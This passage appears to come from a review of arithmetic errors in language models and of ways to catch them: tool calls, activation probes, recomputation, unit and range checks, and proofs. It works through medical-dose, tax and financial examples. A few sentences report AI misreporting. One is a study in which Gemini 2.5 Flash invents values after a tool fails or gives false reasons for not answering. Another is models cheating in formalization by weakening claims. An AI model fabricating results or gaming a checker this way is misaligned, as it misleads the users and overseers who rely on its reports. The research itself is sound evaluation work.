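|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 578 | 24% | 45% |
| Qwen3 4B | 834 | 70% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,623 | 74% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,085 | 75% | 31% |

Linear probes could often read from the activations whether a model needed the calculator, but this information had little influence on whether the model called it. In the late layers at the last token, the direction for needing the calculator was almost at right angles to the direction for calling it. When Cheng and colleagues used the probe to force or block calls, the share of inappropriate decisions on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6 to 9.4 per cent for Qwen3 8B and from 37.8 to 14.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

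This is a promising use for a probe, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary calculation. Cheng and colleagues measured the calls but not the final answers. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured both with a similar probe on GSM-Hard. Probe-guided calls raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B from 65 to 67 per cent but lowered that of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from 51 to 43 per cent. The probe increased the share of problems for which Mistral called the calculator from 5 to 43 per cent, but more calls help only if the model also uses the tool well.

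Larger and newer models skip tools too. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks that required a tool, in finance, medicine and other fields. The best model, Grok 4.3, skipped the tool 11.8 per cent of the time. These tools looked up facts such as share prices, so the figure may not apply to calculators.

### Choosing the inputs and writing the expression

A model that calls a tool has to supply the right numbers, and taking a real number from the wrong place seems to be a common mistake. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A program that only checked whether a number appeared in the files would have accepted 87 to 95 per cent of these.

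Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a checker that also compares the text around a claim with the labels on the data. Human reviewers could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but it certified only about a quarter of all claims. Most of the rest were also traceable, so a missing certificate is a reason to check a number but not evidence that it is wrong.

The expression can also be wrong when all the inputs are right. In the smallest model Liu and Ran tested, Qwen3 0.6B, accuracy with Lean fell from 86.5 to 44.0 per cent as the number of operations rose from two to four. The share of programs that ran fell only from 98.3 to 96.3 per cent, so most of the additional errors came from programs that ran but gave the wrong answer.

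### Running the code and rounding the result

Programs that crash are less dangerous because the failure is visible. *SMART* (2025) gives the example of a program that calls the function "ceil" to round up without loading it first. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), some scripts contained the code for a line break instead of an actual line break, so anything longer than one line failed. Three older OpenAI models scored 19.7 to 26.9 points lower when they called tools through code than through the standard format.

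Software can also return a slightly wrong number without warning. Most programming languages store decimals by default as binary fractions with about 16 significant digits, a format called floating point. The number 0.1 has no exact binary form, so Python gives 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004. An error this small is harmless in a dose, but it can make a program round a payment to the wrong cent. Python rounds 2.675 to 2.67 instead of 2.68 because the stored binary value is slightly below 2.675. Programmers can avoid this by counting in whole cents or using a decimal number format.

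Exact arithmetic doesn't determine when to round. A tax of 7 per cent on ten items at 0.99 each comes to 0.70 if the program rounds the tax on every item, but 0.69 if it rounds only the total. Both calculations are correct, and the tax rules determine which one applies. Models may also truncate a number when they should round it. According to *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the truncated value in 17 of 25 test cases and GPT-5.1 in 14 of 19, despite instructions to round.

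### Getting the result into the answer

A model can write a different number even after the tool has returned the correct one. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied models that write and run Python while solving mathematical problems. One problem asked for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The code correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached in its own reasoning. The study tested four models on four sets of problems, and in every combination at least 15 per cent of the wrong answers were of this kind.

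Xu and colleagues reduced the problem with a confidence score, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its code. They told the model to accept the code's result if the score was above a threshold and to reconsider its reasoning otherwise. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models. The score reflects how confidently the model wrote the code, so it would not reveal a confident misreading of the question.

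Small models can fail at this step almost completely. Wu and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B to square numbers of up to 40 digits. It called the calculator for all 1,000 problems and got every answer wrong. On easier multiplications, making the model use the calculator turned 166 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected none.

A tool may also fail to return a value. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as account balances with tools that always failed. In 14.1 per cent of its responses, the model either stated a value that the tool had not supplied or gave a false reason for not answering. This happened 45.3 per cent of the time when the tool reported success but had blanked out the value, and never when the tool reported an error. Requiring the model to write, before answering, whether the retrieval had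 succeeded cut the overall rate to 0.87 per cent. A calculation tool should therefore report every failure explicitly rather than return an empty result.

Software can remove most of the risk that the model miscopies the result by inserting it directly into the answer. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) describes a related safeguard, in which the program that displays the answer marks a number as verified only if it is linked to a source value and passes fixed checks. A number that the model altered would appear without the mark.

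### Recomputing a figure already written

Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, built software that checks figures about companies after a model has written them. It takes the inputs from machine-readable company filings. The formula comes from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions, but never from the model's answer. The software accepts the answer if

|recomputed value − model's figure| ≤ τ,

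where τ is half a unit in the last digit that the filing reports. For amounts in whole millions, τ is 0.5 million, which allows for rounding. If the software can't establish an input or a formula, it gives no verdict.

On 600 questions answered by Qwen3 30B, VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones. The result is less surprising because Hall and colleagues built these questions from the same declared subtotals that VeriFin can use as formulas. On a set of questions from another source, VeriFin again accepted no wrong answers, but it accepted or rejected only 49 to 82 per cent of the answers, depending on the model.

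VeriFin's rejections are less reliable than its acceptances. GPT-5.5 got 3 of the 600 questions wrong. VeriFin rejected all 3, along with 37 correct answers, so only 7.5 per cent of its rejections were correct. Some of the wrong rejections came from VeriFin's own set-up errors, such as comparing a correct figure for 2025 with data for 2026. VeriFin uses a language model to interpret the question, so language models' mistakes can still affect the check.

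Another advantage of separate software is that it always runs. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested a system called Skepthical, which uses Python and other tools on every claim it checks in a scientific paper. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had the same tools but used them on only a fraction of the cases. Skepthical detected 80 per cent of the numerical errors. A leading language model matched this without tools, but readers could not rerun its calculations.

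### A second derivation

A stronger check is to calculate the same number by a different method. This works only if the two methods don't make the same mistake, and asking a second language model is a weak way to ensure that. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent right, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

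Both studies used multiple-choice questions, where wrong answers can coincide by chance. Two independent errors in a long multiplication would rarely produce the same number. But two models that both overlook the word "pounds" will get 795 mg, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A second derivation is more convincing if it uses a different formula and takes its inputs from a different record.

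### Units and plausible ranges

Software can attach a unit to every number and carry it through the calculation. *CORSIKA 8* (2026) describes a physics program that fails to compile if, for instance, a formula adds a length to a time. The program also converts all values to common base units. The dose example requires this conversion because pounds and kilograms both measure mass, so checking only the kind of quantity would not catch the error. Given 15 mg/kg and 53 lb, software that converts units would compute about 361 mg.

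Conversion factors can also be wrong. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (2026) presents a method that can certify, for some programs, that no error in a conversion factor could change the answer. For others, the method either reports the ratio by which such an error would scale the answer or is inconclusive. All unit checks rely on correct labels. If someone records 53 lb as 53 kg, the units are still consistent, but the dose is wrong.

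A range check can catch some cases where a model mislabels a quantity. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system that reads values from physics papers, one of which plotted the square of the quantity the system needed. Sometimes both the model and the software took the square root, and sometimes neither did, which made the results wrong by about eight orders of magnitude. Now only the software does the conversion, after checking whether the values are plausible for the quantity the model named.

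Range checks catch a wrong value only if it is also unusual. An error of eight orders of magnitude usually is, but confusing pounds with kilograms changes a weight by a factor of 2.2, which often leaves it within the normal range. A weight of 53 kg is ordinary for an adult, so the check would need the patient's age to flag it as wrong for a young child.

### Reconciling totals

Many figures belong to a set that has to add up. Hall and colleagues give Apple's income statement for 2025 as an example, with amounts in millions of dollars. Research costs of 34,550 and selling and administrative costs of 27,601 bring operating expenses to 62,151. Subtracting these from the gross profit of 195,201 leaves 133,050, the operating income Apple reports. If a model had left out the research costs or swapped two digits, the figures would not match.

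Reconciliation works only if the total comes from a source other than the figures being tested and the errors do not cancel out. It also doesn't detect when the whole set of figures is the wrong one. For example, if the question is about another year but the model takes every figure from the 2024 column, it gets operating expenses of 57,467 and operating income of 123,216, which are consistent with each other and pass the check.

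### Machine-checked proof

A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof by fixed logical rules. It has little advantage over a calculator for checking a single sum. It is more useful for proving statements about all possible inputs, such as that a payroll program never deducts more than a person earns.

The proof guarantees that the formal statement is true, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses what they meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) points out that a successful proof does not show that a statement is faithful, because an unfaithful one can also be provable. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions that warn a model against the most common ways to cheat, such as weakening the claim or choosing definitions that make it trivially true.

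*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) mentions a simple arithmetic trap of this kind, in which subtraction in a formal statement stops at zero. Lean's natural numbers work this way, so 300 − 500 = 0 is provable. A program that stored payments as natural numbers could prove that a customer who has paid 300 of a 500 bill has a balance of zero. Liu and Ran avoided the problem by showing their models an example that used integers, which can be negative.

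### Whether a tool only moves the error

Using a tool can move the error from the calculation into the set-up. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an interpreter faithfully executes a wrong program. Some of the programs Qwen3 0.6B wrote, for example, ran but gave wrong answers.

But "merely" is too strong. If delegation only moved errors around, accuracy would not have risen from 38 to 95 per cent on the six-digit problems. The errors that remain are also easier to inspect, because a program that multiplies a dose per kilogram by a weight of 53 shows a reader which number to look up. How many of these errors software can catch depends on what information it has besides the expression:

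| Set-up error | What software needs to catch it | When it takes the source or a person |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in pounds, formula in kilograms | A unit attached to each input | The label is missing or wrong |
| Item left out or counted twice | An independent total | No such total exists |
| Figure from the wrong year or row | Source data with machine-readable labels | The source is a scan or free text |
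| Wrong formula | An approved formula for the task | It is unclear which rule applies |
| Misread question | A separate, structured record of the request | The request is ambiguous |

The last two rows are the hardest to automate. Software can store the approved formula for a child's dose, but someone has to decide whether it applies to this child and this illness. None of these checks can catch an error in the source document. If a nurse wrote down 34 kg for a child who weighs 24 kg, the units fit, the value is plausible and the multiplication is correct, so only weighing the child again would reveal the mistake.

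## Comparing internal detection with tool checks for high-stakes figures

Suppose a doctor prescribes 15 mg of a medicine per kilogram of body weight for a child who weighs 18 kg. The medicine is a liquid with 120 mg in every 5 mL. To say how much liquid the child should take, a model needs two steps:

dose = 15 × 18 = 270 mg

volume = 270 ÷ 120 × 5 = 11.25 mL.

### Three faults in one dose

The model might miscalculate 15 × 18 as 280, which leads to 11.67 mL. It might read a weight of 39.7 lb as 39.7 kg, which gives 595.5 mg and 24.8 mL, more than twice the right amount. Or it might use the wrong strength, 250 mg in 5 mL, and get 5.4 mL. That volume from the actual bottle contains only about 130 mg, less than half the prescribed dose.

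The table shows which checks would catch each fault, assuming a range check that accepts single doses of up to 500 mg:

| Check | 15 × 18 = 280 | Pounds read as kilograms | Wrong strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own check | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Error detector | Perhaps | No | No |
| Recomputing the written steps | Yes | No | No |
| Range check on the dose | No | Yes | No |
| Comparing inputs with the source | No | Yes | Yes |

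A model reviewing its own answer may accept 280 because the same number appears in both steps. The small models with consistency heads mostly compare numbers already in the text. A model that writes out the multiplication again is more likely to catch the error. It can also detect the other two faults, but only if the prompt contains the child's record and the label on the bottle.

An error detector could also miss the slip. The detectors Sun and colleagues trained check only the first digit, which is 2 in both 270 and 280. In the other two cases, the model calculates correctly, so there is no calculation error to detect.

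Recomputation proves the slip when the software checks both steps. If it checks only the second, it will confirm that 280 ÷ 120 × 5 is 11.67 and miss the slip. The most complete check would catch all three faults by taking the weight and its unit from the record, the strength from the bottle and the rule from the prescription, then recalculating the volume.

### Medical calculation

Much of the evidence on medical arithmetic comes from MedCalc-Bench, a test based on 55 calculators that doctors use. The model must read a patient note, find the right formula and values, and calculate a result. For numerical formulas, the usual scoring accepts answers within 5 per cent of the correct one. If the correct dose were 270 mg, an answer of 280 mg would be 3.7 per cent too high and would still count as correct.

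Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, removed faulty cases from the test and graded every step with a stricter tolerance. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7 to 43.6 per cent. They also counted the errors that Llama 3.1 8B made on the remaining 940 cases when it reasoned in writing, reviewed its own answer, wrote code, or received the formula:

| Type of error | Written reasoning | Own review | Code | Formula supplied | Formula and code |
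|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 757 | 818 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Missing value | 308 | 716 | 430 | 142 | 131 |
| Wrong value from the note | 301 | 370 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
| Unit conversion | 204 | 46 | 181 | 107 | 83 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 101 | 91 | 318 | 74 |

With written reasoning, arithmetic accounted for about 17 per cent of all the errors Wang and colleagues counted, including three types not shown here. Using code instead, the model made 79 per cent fewer arithmetic errors but no fewer formula errors, and it more often missed a value or took the wrong one, so total errors fell by only 6 per cent. When the model reviewed its own work, it also removed most arithmetic errors, but its accuracy on numerical formulas fell from 8.3 to 6.8 per cent. These counts are approximate, because a language model classified the errors and agreed with experts on only 74 per cent of the arithmetic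 labels.

To isolate the effect of code, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, gave models both the formula and the correct values. The models then either calculated the answer themselves or wrote a program for it:

| Model | Own arithmetic | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.0% | 75.3% |
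| Phi-3.5 Mini | 53.0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1% | 31.4% |

The gain for the smaller Qwen model could be due to chance, and Mistral did worse with programs. In the remaining errors the researchers sampled, the programs converted units that needed no conversion or used the band next to the correct one in a scoring table. Given the correct values, a library of 22 handwritten calculators made no errors on the 440 cases it covered, but it gave no answer to the other 660. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues recommend using a verified calculator where one exists, using a generated program where none does, and giving no answer where neither is trustworthy.

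A program can also be written and tested once, then reused for every patient. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, had GPT-5.5 write a program for each of the 55 calculators and used a fine-tuned Qwen3 8B only to extract the values from the notes. Accuracy was 86.7 per cent, compared with 69.5 per cent when the fine-tuned Qwen model answered directly. Of the 146 errors, 80 involved a wrong value from the note. The other 66 came from the programs, including mistakes in rounding and answer format.

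One of these programs converts doses between steroids. It checked for the word "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", so it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg, even though its arithmetic was correct. This bug would affect every patient on hydrocortisone, but a single correction would fix it for all of them.

Even a long-established calculator can be wrong. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators. In one, a misspelled variable name removed the points for liver disease from every affected patient's score, so recomputing a score with that calculator would confirm the wrong result.

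Some unsafe answers contain no number to check. In an example from *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 recommended amoxicillin at "standard dosing" for a 17 kg child with an ear infection, when it should have given a weight-based dose of about 1,360 to 1,530 mg a day. Neither a calculator nor an error detector would have flagged the omission. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) likewise reports that failures to account for the patient's context outnumbered factual errors by six to one.

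### Tax returns

Correct arithmetic can also produce a wrong tax bill. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) gave models all the information they needed to complete 51 fairly simple US tax returns. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every checked line right on only 32 per cent of the returns, or 52 per cent if errors of up to 5 dollars per line were allowed.

Many of the small differences came from using the wrong method. For a head of household with a taxable income of 26,000 dollars, Claude Opus 4 applied the tax rates directly:

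16,550 × 10% + 9,450 × 12% = 2,789 dollars.

The calculation of 2,789 dollars is correct, but the official instructions require taxpayers with an income below 100,000 dollars to look up the amount in a table. The table gives 2,792 dollars for all incomes from 26,000 up to 26,050 dollars, which is the tax on the middle of that range. The error is in the set-up, so a calculator would also give 2,789 dollars.

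Bock and colleagues also report frequent "calculation errors", but their main example is again a problem set up wrongly. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the wrong poverty threshold and confused the lines of a form. We therefore can't tell from the label how many mistakes a calculator could have prevented.

Programs help much more with tax than code alone did with the medical notes, because the model can follow the official forms line by line. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) compared direct answers with programs that models wrote from the forms and instructions. The table shows the percentage of returns for 2025 with no errors:

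| Model | Direct answer | Direct, with web search | Program, first attempt | Program, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38 | 66 | 95 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 64 | 52.5 | 95 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40 | 48 | 55 | 92.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 | – | 62.5 | 95 |

The models corrected the programs by comparing their output with a separate set of completed returns. Judging by the percentages, the direct answers seem to have covered 50 returns and the programs 40, so the comparison isn't exact. Web search also improved the direct answers considerably. Since search doesn't make a model better at multiplication, many of the original errors probably came from missing or outdated rules.

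Han and colleagues then compared 50 lines of a program by Claude Opus 5.5 with the corresponding reference code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, proved 43 of them equivalent and found inputs that produced different results for the other seven. Six of these differences came from errors in the generated program. The seventh came from an error in the reference code, which used $400,000 for some widowed taxpayers where the instructions specify $200,000.

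### Financial reporting

Companies in the United States file their accounts in a format that labels each number with its meaning and period. *FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses these filings for a task in which a system has to find a reported number, then calculate what it should be from related numbers. An answer counts as an extraction error if the system gets the reported number wrong, and as a calculation error if only the calculated number is wrong.

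A competition in 2026 used this task with 680 cases. The two best entries got 97.8 per cent right and made 12 and 13 calculation errors. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) shows that almost none of these errors can have been arithmetic mistakes.

The argument relies on one of the task's three accounting rules, which flags numbers that should not be negative. In all 110 published practice cases for this rule, the correct calculated value was the reported value with its sign reversed. One of the best entries made 14 errors on such cases, but only 3 of its errors in the whole test were in extraction or formatting. At least 14 − 3 = 11 of its 12 calculation errors must therefore be on cases where the only calculation needed was to reverse the sign of the right number. For the other entry, the figure is at least 12 of 13.

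These entries must have chosen the wrong number or the wrong method. Beskorovainyi assumes that the competition cases follow the same pattern as the practice cases, which is likely given what the rule does. In other benchmarks, the term "calculation error" may likewise include mistakes that neither a calculator nor an arithmetic error detector would catch.

### What each method can offer

| Method | Faults it covers | Earliest warning | Certainty | Access needed | Cost | Fails together with the model |
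|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own check | Any fault it recognizes | After the figure | Low to moderate | Text | Additional tokens | Often |
| Error detector | Calculation errors | Just before the figure | A probability | Activations | Very low to run, but needs training and upkeep | Partly, as it reads the same activations |
| Recomputation | Calculation errors | Once the figure and its expression exist | Proof for that expression | An expression | Milliseconds | Only if the model supplies wrong inputs or a wrong formula |
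| Range check | Implausible values | Once the figure exists | Varies with the limits | Limits for the quantity | Milliseconds | Rarely, but misses plausible errors |
| Comparison with source | Wrong inputs and units | Before the calculation | High if labels are clear | Original records | Milliseconds for structured data, minutes for a person | If the model interprets the source |

Repeated answers from one model can still share the same error. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system that uses a model to challenge claims on which ten attempts at a task agree. With Claude Opus 4.8, the system upheld some values that all ten attempts had got wrong.

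Reading activations takes less compute than running a second model on the answer. In *HSRM* (2026), a small network scores a solution from at most 100 activation vectors, while one text-based checker runs a 7-billion-parameter model on the whole solution. However, reading activations doesn't save compute compared with using a calculator.

### Figures without a written calculation

An error detector has the clearest advantage over a tool check when a figure appears in prose without its calculation. If the model writes only "give 11.67 mL", software has no expression to evaluate and would have to reconstruct one from the rest of the conversation. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) judges that software can rebuild the equation for many mathematical problems, but can only partly check units or whether an answer accounts for every stated condition.

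A detector doesn't need the expression, but it is least reliable in free text, where the best one for Gemma 2 2B was only 72 per cent accurate. Simpler signals may also do almost as well. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that activations add little to error predictions based on features of the output, such as token probabilities. This finding isn't specific to arithmetic, but an arithmetic detector should still have to beat predictions based on those features alone.

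### Choosing which figures to recompute

If checking every figure with a tool is impractical, a detector could select those most likely to be wrong. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on arithmetic, factual questions and step-by-step procedures in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. Their probe uses a model's activations before it answers to predict whether it would fail without a tool. Across six Qwen and Llama models, the probe's AUROC was 89 to 96 per cent. Using it to decide when to call a tool reduced calls by 38 per cent and accuracy by 1.7 per cent.

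The test includes multiplications of numbers in the trillions, so the probe may partly be detecting long numbers. On tasks of medium difficulty, which models sometimes solve alone, its AUROC was 83 to 91 per cent. That is still useful for avoiding paid web searches, but calculator calls are free, so it makes little sense to accept more errors to avoid them.

Wu and colleagues also limited models to using a calculator for at most 20 per cent of the problems in GSM-Hard. Letting a probe choose the problems raised accuracy by at most three percentage points compared with the models' own choices. The Mistral model again did worse with the probe. The most encouraging result came from Gemma 3 27B with no limit on calculator use, where the probe cut its use from 94 to 29 per cent of problems while accuracy rose from 56 to 59 per cent.

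A simple calculation shows when such a selection is worthwhile. Let *q* be the chance that a figure is wrong, *H* the cost of leaving the error in place, and *k* the cost of recomputing the figure. If recomputation finds every error, it pays when

*q* · *H* > *k*.

The earlier detector had a precision of 8.3 per cent when 1 per cent of figures were wrong, and 0.11 per cent of the figures it did not flag were wrong. If a person's check costs 1 dollar, a flagged figure is worth checking when an error would cost more than 12 dollars, and an unflagged one when an error would cost more than about 890 dollars. The detector therefore changes the decision only when an error would cost between these two amounts. A seriously wrong dose would usually cost more, so someone should check doses even when the detector does not flag them.

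If software recomputes a figure for a hundredth of a cent, the upper limit falls to about 9 cents. For almost any payment, tax bill or dose, recomputing every figure is then better than recomputing only those a detector flags.

### Warning before an agent acts

An AI agent can act on a wrong number before anyone reads it, for example by sending a payment. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) investigates probes that read the activations at the last token of a tool call and predict whether the call is wrong. An alarm at that point could stop the payment, but the program that carries out the call could also recompute the amount before sending it. A detector would therefore be most useful for mistakes that software can't easily check.

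An internal detector would also have to work in unusual situations. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) trained probes only on normal conditions, then tested them under both normal conditions and attack on three models, including Qwen2.5 7B and 14B. The probes did not consistently outperform token probabilities, entropy or agreement between repeated answers. In one type of attack on Qwen2.5 14B, all of these simpler measures did better than the probe.

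### Whether to recompute everything

Recomputation is rarely too slow to use when the inputs are already structured. Beskorovainyi's checker, which uses no language model, processed all 680 financial cases in about 1.4 seconds, or 2 milliseconds each. It got 95.3 per cent of the final test right.

Free text takes more computation because a model has to extract the inputs. Zhong and colleagues needed about 2.6 seconds per patient note on two graphics cards. Writing and testing the 55 programs took 147 calls to GPT-5.5 and about 600,000 tokens, but they only had to do this once. This time and computation are small concerns compared with the harm a wrong dose can do.

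The harder part of a tool check is extracting the right inputs. More than half of the errors that Zhong and colleagues found came from extracting the wrong values, and recomputing with those values would give the same wrong result. An arithmetic error detector would not catch these errors either. It would add something only when the calculation is wrong and software cannot recover the expression behind the figure. For a dose, withholding such a figure until a person has checked it would be safer than relying on a lack of warning. In a live conversation about less important figures, a quick but uncertain warning may be better than none.

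No published study seems to have compared an arithmetic error detector with independent recomputation on the same figures. Wu and colleagues come closest, but they used a probe to decide when to call a calculator and did not compare how many errors each method detects. Sun and colleagues had the model try again when the detector flagged an error, and did not use a calculator. A calculator would find every error in bare sums, so a more informative test would use ordinary documents and count the errors that the detector finds in figures that software fails to extract.
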